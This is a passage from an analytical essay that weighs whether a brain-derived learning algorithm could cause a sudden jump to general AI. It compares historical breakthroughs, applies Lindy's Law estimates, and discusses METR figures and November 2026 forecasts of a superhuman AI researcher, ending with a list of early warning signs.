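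Byrnes replies that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years, and he can't see what that would be. The critic proposes efficiency as the bottleneck, because improving a method from 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient could take years.

A discussion among Astral Codex Ten readers suggests how Byrnes could still be right. If an AI learned on the job 100 times more slowly than a person, an employer would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10. One reader argues that nobody would use such a system, so it might seem worthless until it was nearly as efficient as people. However, researchers would notice if the number of demonstrations fell from 1,000 to 100, even if customers didn't, so experts could still have a clear warning.

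### How often technology jumps

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely gain massive new capabilities through a breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases and baseball bats show that people can overlook simple ideas, but they are poor examples of massive new capabilities.

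Better comparisons show that a discovery can be sudden while its effects take years:

| Breakthrough | The sudden part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938 | A reactor in 1942 and a bomb in 1945, after an enormous industrial effort |
| High-temperature superconductors | Two IBM researchers found a new class of material in 1986, and the record temperature soon rose from 23 to 93 degrees above absolute zero | Still mostly specialised uses after 40 years |
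| Deep learning for images | In 2012 three researchers cut the error rate in the ImageNet competition from 26% to 15%, using two gaming graphics cards | Ten years until ChatGPT |
| Bitcoin | The network started within three months of the paper that proposed it | Four years until all bitcoins together were worth $1 billion |

The ImageNet result is the most relevant, and it partly supports Byrnes. A tiny team with cheap hardware made a bigger jump than the previous trend implied, using ideas that most of the field had neglected. But the winning program could only sort photographs, and turning deep learning into a general technology took far more computing power, data and research.

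Byrnes could reply that those resources now exist. Fission needed new factories, whereas a new learning algorithm could run on chips that companies have already bought. This is a strong reason to expect a shorter delay than in the past, but engineers would still have to make the algorithm work.

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable problem can stay unsolved for a long time even if its solution is elegant. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, and the Lean community certified the proof. This supports the idea that a famous problem can be solved suddenly after more than a century of failure. Alpöge guided part of the work, but the proof also suggests that the kind of AI Byrnes considers wrong could help make the discovery.

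### Many small discoveries and many failed theories

The brain's intelligence could come from hundreds of mechanisms that each help a little, rather than from a simple core. Engineers would then have to find these mechanisms one at a time, so progress would be gradual, and people outside the field could follow it.

Defenders of the simple core can answer that engineers don't need the whole brain. An AGI could do without the circuits that coordinate vomiting, for instance. They can add that a learning algorithm general enough to handle both music and chemistry can't depend on much specific knowledge. These are reasonable answers, but they set no clear limit on how complicated the useful part might be. The critic notes that the main ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet turning them into today's models took many years of research.

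Byrnes says that there are dozens of theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, that they all disagree, and that the simulations built on them are unimpressive toys. Someone with a correct and complete theory should be able to build a working cortex in software, so the weak simulations are strong evidence that nobody has published such a theory. Byrnes compares this to the study of cause and effect, where experts were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

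A neuroscientist interviewed by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre doubts that we will fully understand the brain in our lifetime, because there will always be more detailed questions to ask. AI researchers could manage with much less, since an engineer who wants the brain's learning rule doesn't need to know how the brain controls digestion. But according to Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, as the maps grow, so does the evidence that understanding a brain takes much more than mapping it. Larger maps alone are therefore unlikely to end the disagreement between theories.

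### Estimating the chance from the waiting time

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the time since earlier discoveries to estimate when the next one will come. It answers people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach. The method is Lindy's Law, which says that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that it ends within the next t years is:

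t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance in the next three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Modern deep learning is 16 years old by the post's count, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within about five years. Even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore take seriously the possibility that it arrives by the early 2030s.

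Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends Lindy's Law as the default for someone who doesn't understand the process behind a trend. That is fair, but the law's estimate depends heavily on where the count begins. For the brain's learning rule, a natural starting point is 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the kind of rule now called Hebbian. After 77 years without a rule that explains how the cortex learns, Lindy's Law gives a 1.3% chance of finding one in the next year and an 11% chance in the next ten. The chance reaches 25% after 26 years.

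These figures are probably too low, because far more people now work on the brain and on AI than in 1949, and they have much better tools. But the figures show why a new AI paradigm from any source is more likely than one from brain research. Engineers can also find new methods in other fields, such as mathematics, or by accident.

The post also explains why a new paradigm might not cause a jump. AI companies have little reason to abandon language models as long as making them larger keeps improving them. If that stopped working, the companies would go through a few months of confusion while they tried ideas that researchers had already proposed. They already have the computing power to scale up whatever worked, so progress might then continue from where it left off. Even a crucial discovery could therefore fit the existing trend.

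This account of how companies would respond is plausible, but it assumes the new method starts out about as capable as the old one. Byrnes instead expects a method that looks useless for years and then passes everything else, so companies would have no reason to pay attention to it until very late.

### How AI changes the odds

AI could make a brain-derived breakthrough more likely by speeding up the research. Jain and a co-author expect AI to drive much of the next progress in connectomics, including simulations that predict what circuits do. Laboratory work would still take time, since a mouse can't learn a task any faster.

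AI could speed up theoretical work more than mapping. If the 100,000 papers that Byrnes mentions average 10,000 words, they contain a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens. At a few dollars per million tokens, an AI model could read them all for less than $10,000. It could then propose learning rules and test them in small networks around the clock. Since this is already affordable, the lack of a known breakthrough suggests that the papers don't contain what a breakthrough needs or that current models can't recognise it, though better models might.

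Byrnes doubts that language models will become more than helpful tools like search engines. He adds that it wouldn't matter much to him if they did find the new paradigm, because the dangerous period would begin afterwards. But his doubt about language models is becoming harder to hold. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern".

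There are also numbers for one company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the results. METR used a combined score for Anthropic's models across many tests, which had been rising by about 15 points a year. Since October 2025 it has risen by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself now causes about 80% of the extra speed, which implies a speed-up from AI of about:

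1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7

The 80% is a subjective guess, and the public version leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. The acceleration is probably real, but with other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be only 8%.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts because of these estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they had recently thought a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 was very unlikely, with a chance below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They expect that a company would by then rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers.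 They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. The group's view has changed a lot within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that estimate to 75% in July, and in November they judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

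A simple calculation shows what such forecasts mean for a breakthrough from the brain. If two events have constant yearly rates a and b, the chance that the second happens first is:

b / (a + b)

An even chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 corresponds to a yearly rate of about 0.61. Lindy's Law gives a 1.3% chance per year of discovering the brain's learning rule. At these rates, that discovery would come before expert-level AI only 2% of the time. If AI made brain research ten times as productive, this would rise to about 18%. Someone who thinks other AI has only a 5% chance per year would put the figure at 21%, even without that increase in productivity.

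The rates are rough, and building AGI would take more work after the rule is found. But by this calculation, anyone who accepts the November forecasts should expect other AI to arrive first, even if Byrnes is right about the brain. Sceptics of language models have more reason to watch neuroscience.

If general AI arrives in 2027, it won't be a sudden breakthrough in the sense used here, because forecasters will have predicted it from existing trends. It could still surprise most people. It might also find the brain's learning rule soon afterwards, if that rule is worth having.

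### What would have to be true for a map to cause a jump

A brain map could trigger a sudden advance in AI only if all of these conditions held:

| Condition | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The map includes the circuits that matter for general learning | Researchers have only small samples of mammalian cortex |
| It shows something about learning that recordings and theory had missed | This has happened in an electric fish, but not in the cortex |
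| Somebody recognises the principle and can state it as an algorithm | No theory of the cortex has produced a capable system |
| The algorithm beats the methods engineers have by then | No network based on a connectome does so on a standard benchmark |
| It works on existing chips without years of further development | Unknown, though companies have plenty of chips |
| Weaker versions don't reveal its promise years earlier | Unknown, and the main dispute between Byrnes and the critic |
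| Other AI has not already reached the same level | Doubtful, if the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right |

Some of these conditions make others less likely. If an algorithm is simple enough for engineers to use within months, somebody might also invent it without a map. One so strange that only a map could reveal it would probably take longer to understand and use.

There would also be years of notice before a map of a whole mouse brain was finished, because the imaging takes years and partial maps would come first. A sudden improvement in tracing software could shorten the last stage, but the earlier work would still be visible. However, the important insight might come from a small part of the map before the rest was finished, so the completion date is a poor guide to when a breakthrough would happen.

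### Early signs

Evidence that Byrnes's kind of breakthrough was approaching would probably appear first in small experiments. He expects the crucial method to remain as obscure as probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that does well on a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses but gets little attention. Sales and the size of data centres would therefore be poor indicators. Better ones include:

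- **Learning from much less data.** A small network starts from random weights and learns a standard task with a tenth of the usual examples, and other laboratories repeat the result. The gap keeps growing as the network gets larger.
- **Lasting learning on the job.** A system learns new skills for months without forgetting old ones, and needs fewer demonstrations each year.
- **Agreement about the cortex.** Rival theorists accept one account of what the layers do, and it predicts how connections change in experiments that nobody used to develop it.
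- **A rule that survives transfer.** Engineers take a learning rule from an animal, run it in an ordinary network and beat well-tuned backpropagation with the same data and computing power.
- **Unusual silence.** Companies hire neuroscientists who study learning, and those people stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

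Watching for abilities makes more sense than watching for particular techniques. Mineault found that neuroscientists' 2014 forecasts were sometimes right about which tools would be valuable but wrong about how people would build them. Forecasts about learning rules could easily go wrong in the same way.

Impressive demonstrations can be misleading. After the male fly map came out in September 2026, software engineers used it to run the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and it could also play Super Mario 64. Like Eon's virtual fly, these demonstrations are weak evidence unless a scrambled version of the same brain does worse. It would be much stronger evidence if the real wiring learned new games in far fewer attempts than both a scrambled version and a good conventional network.
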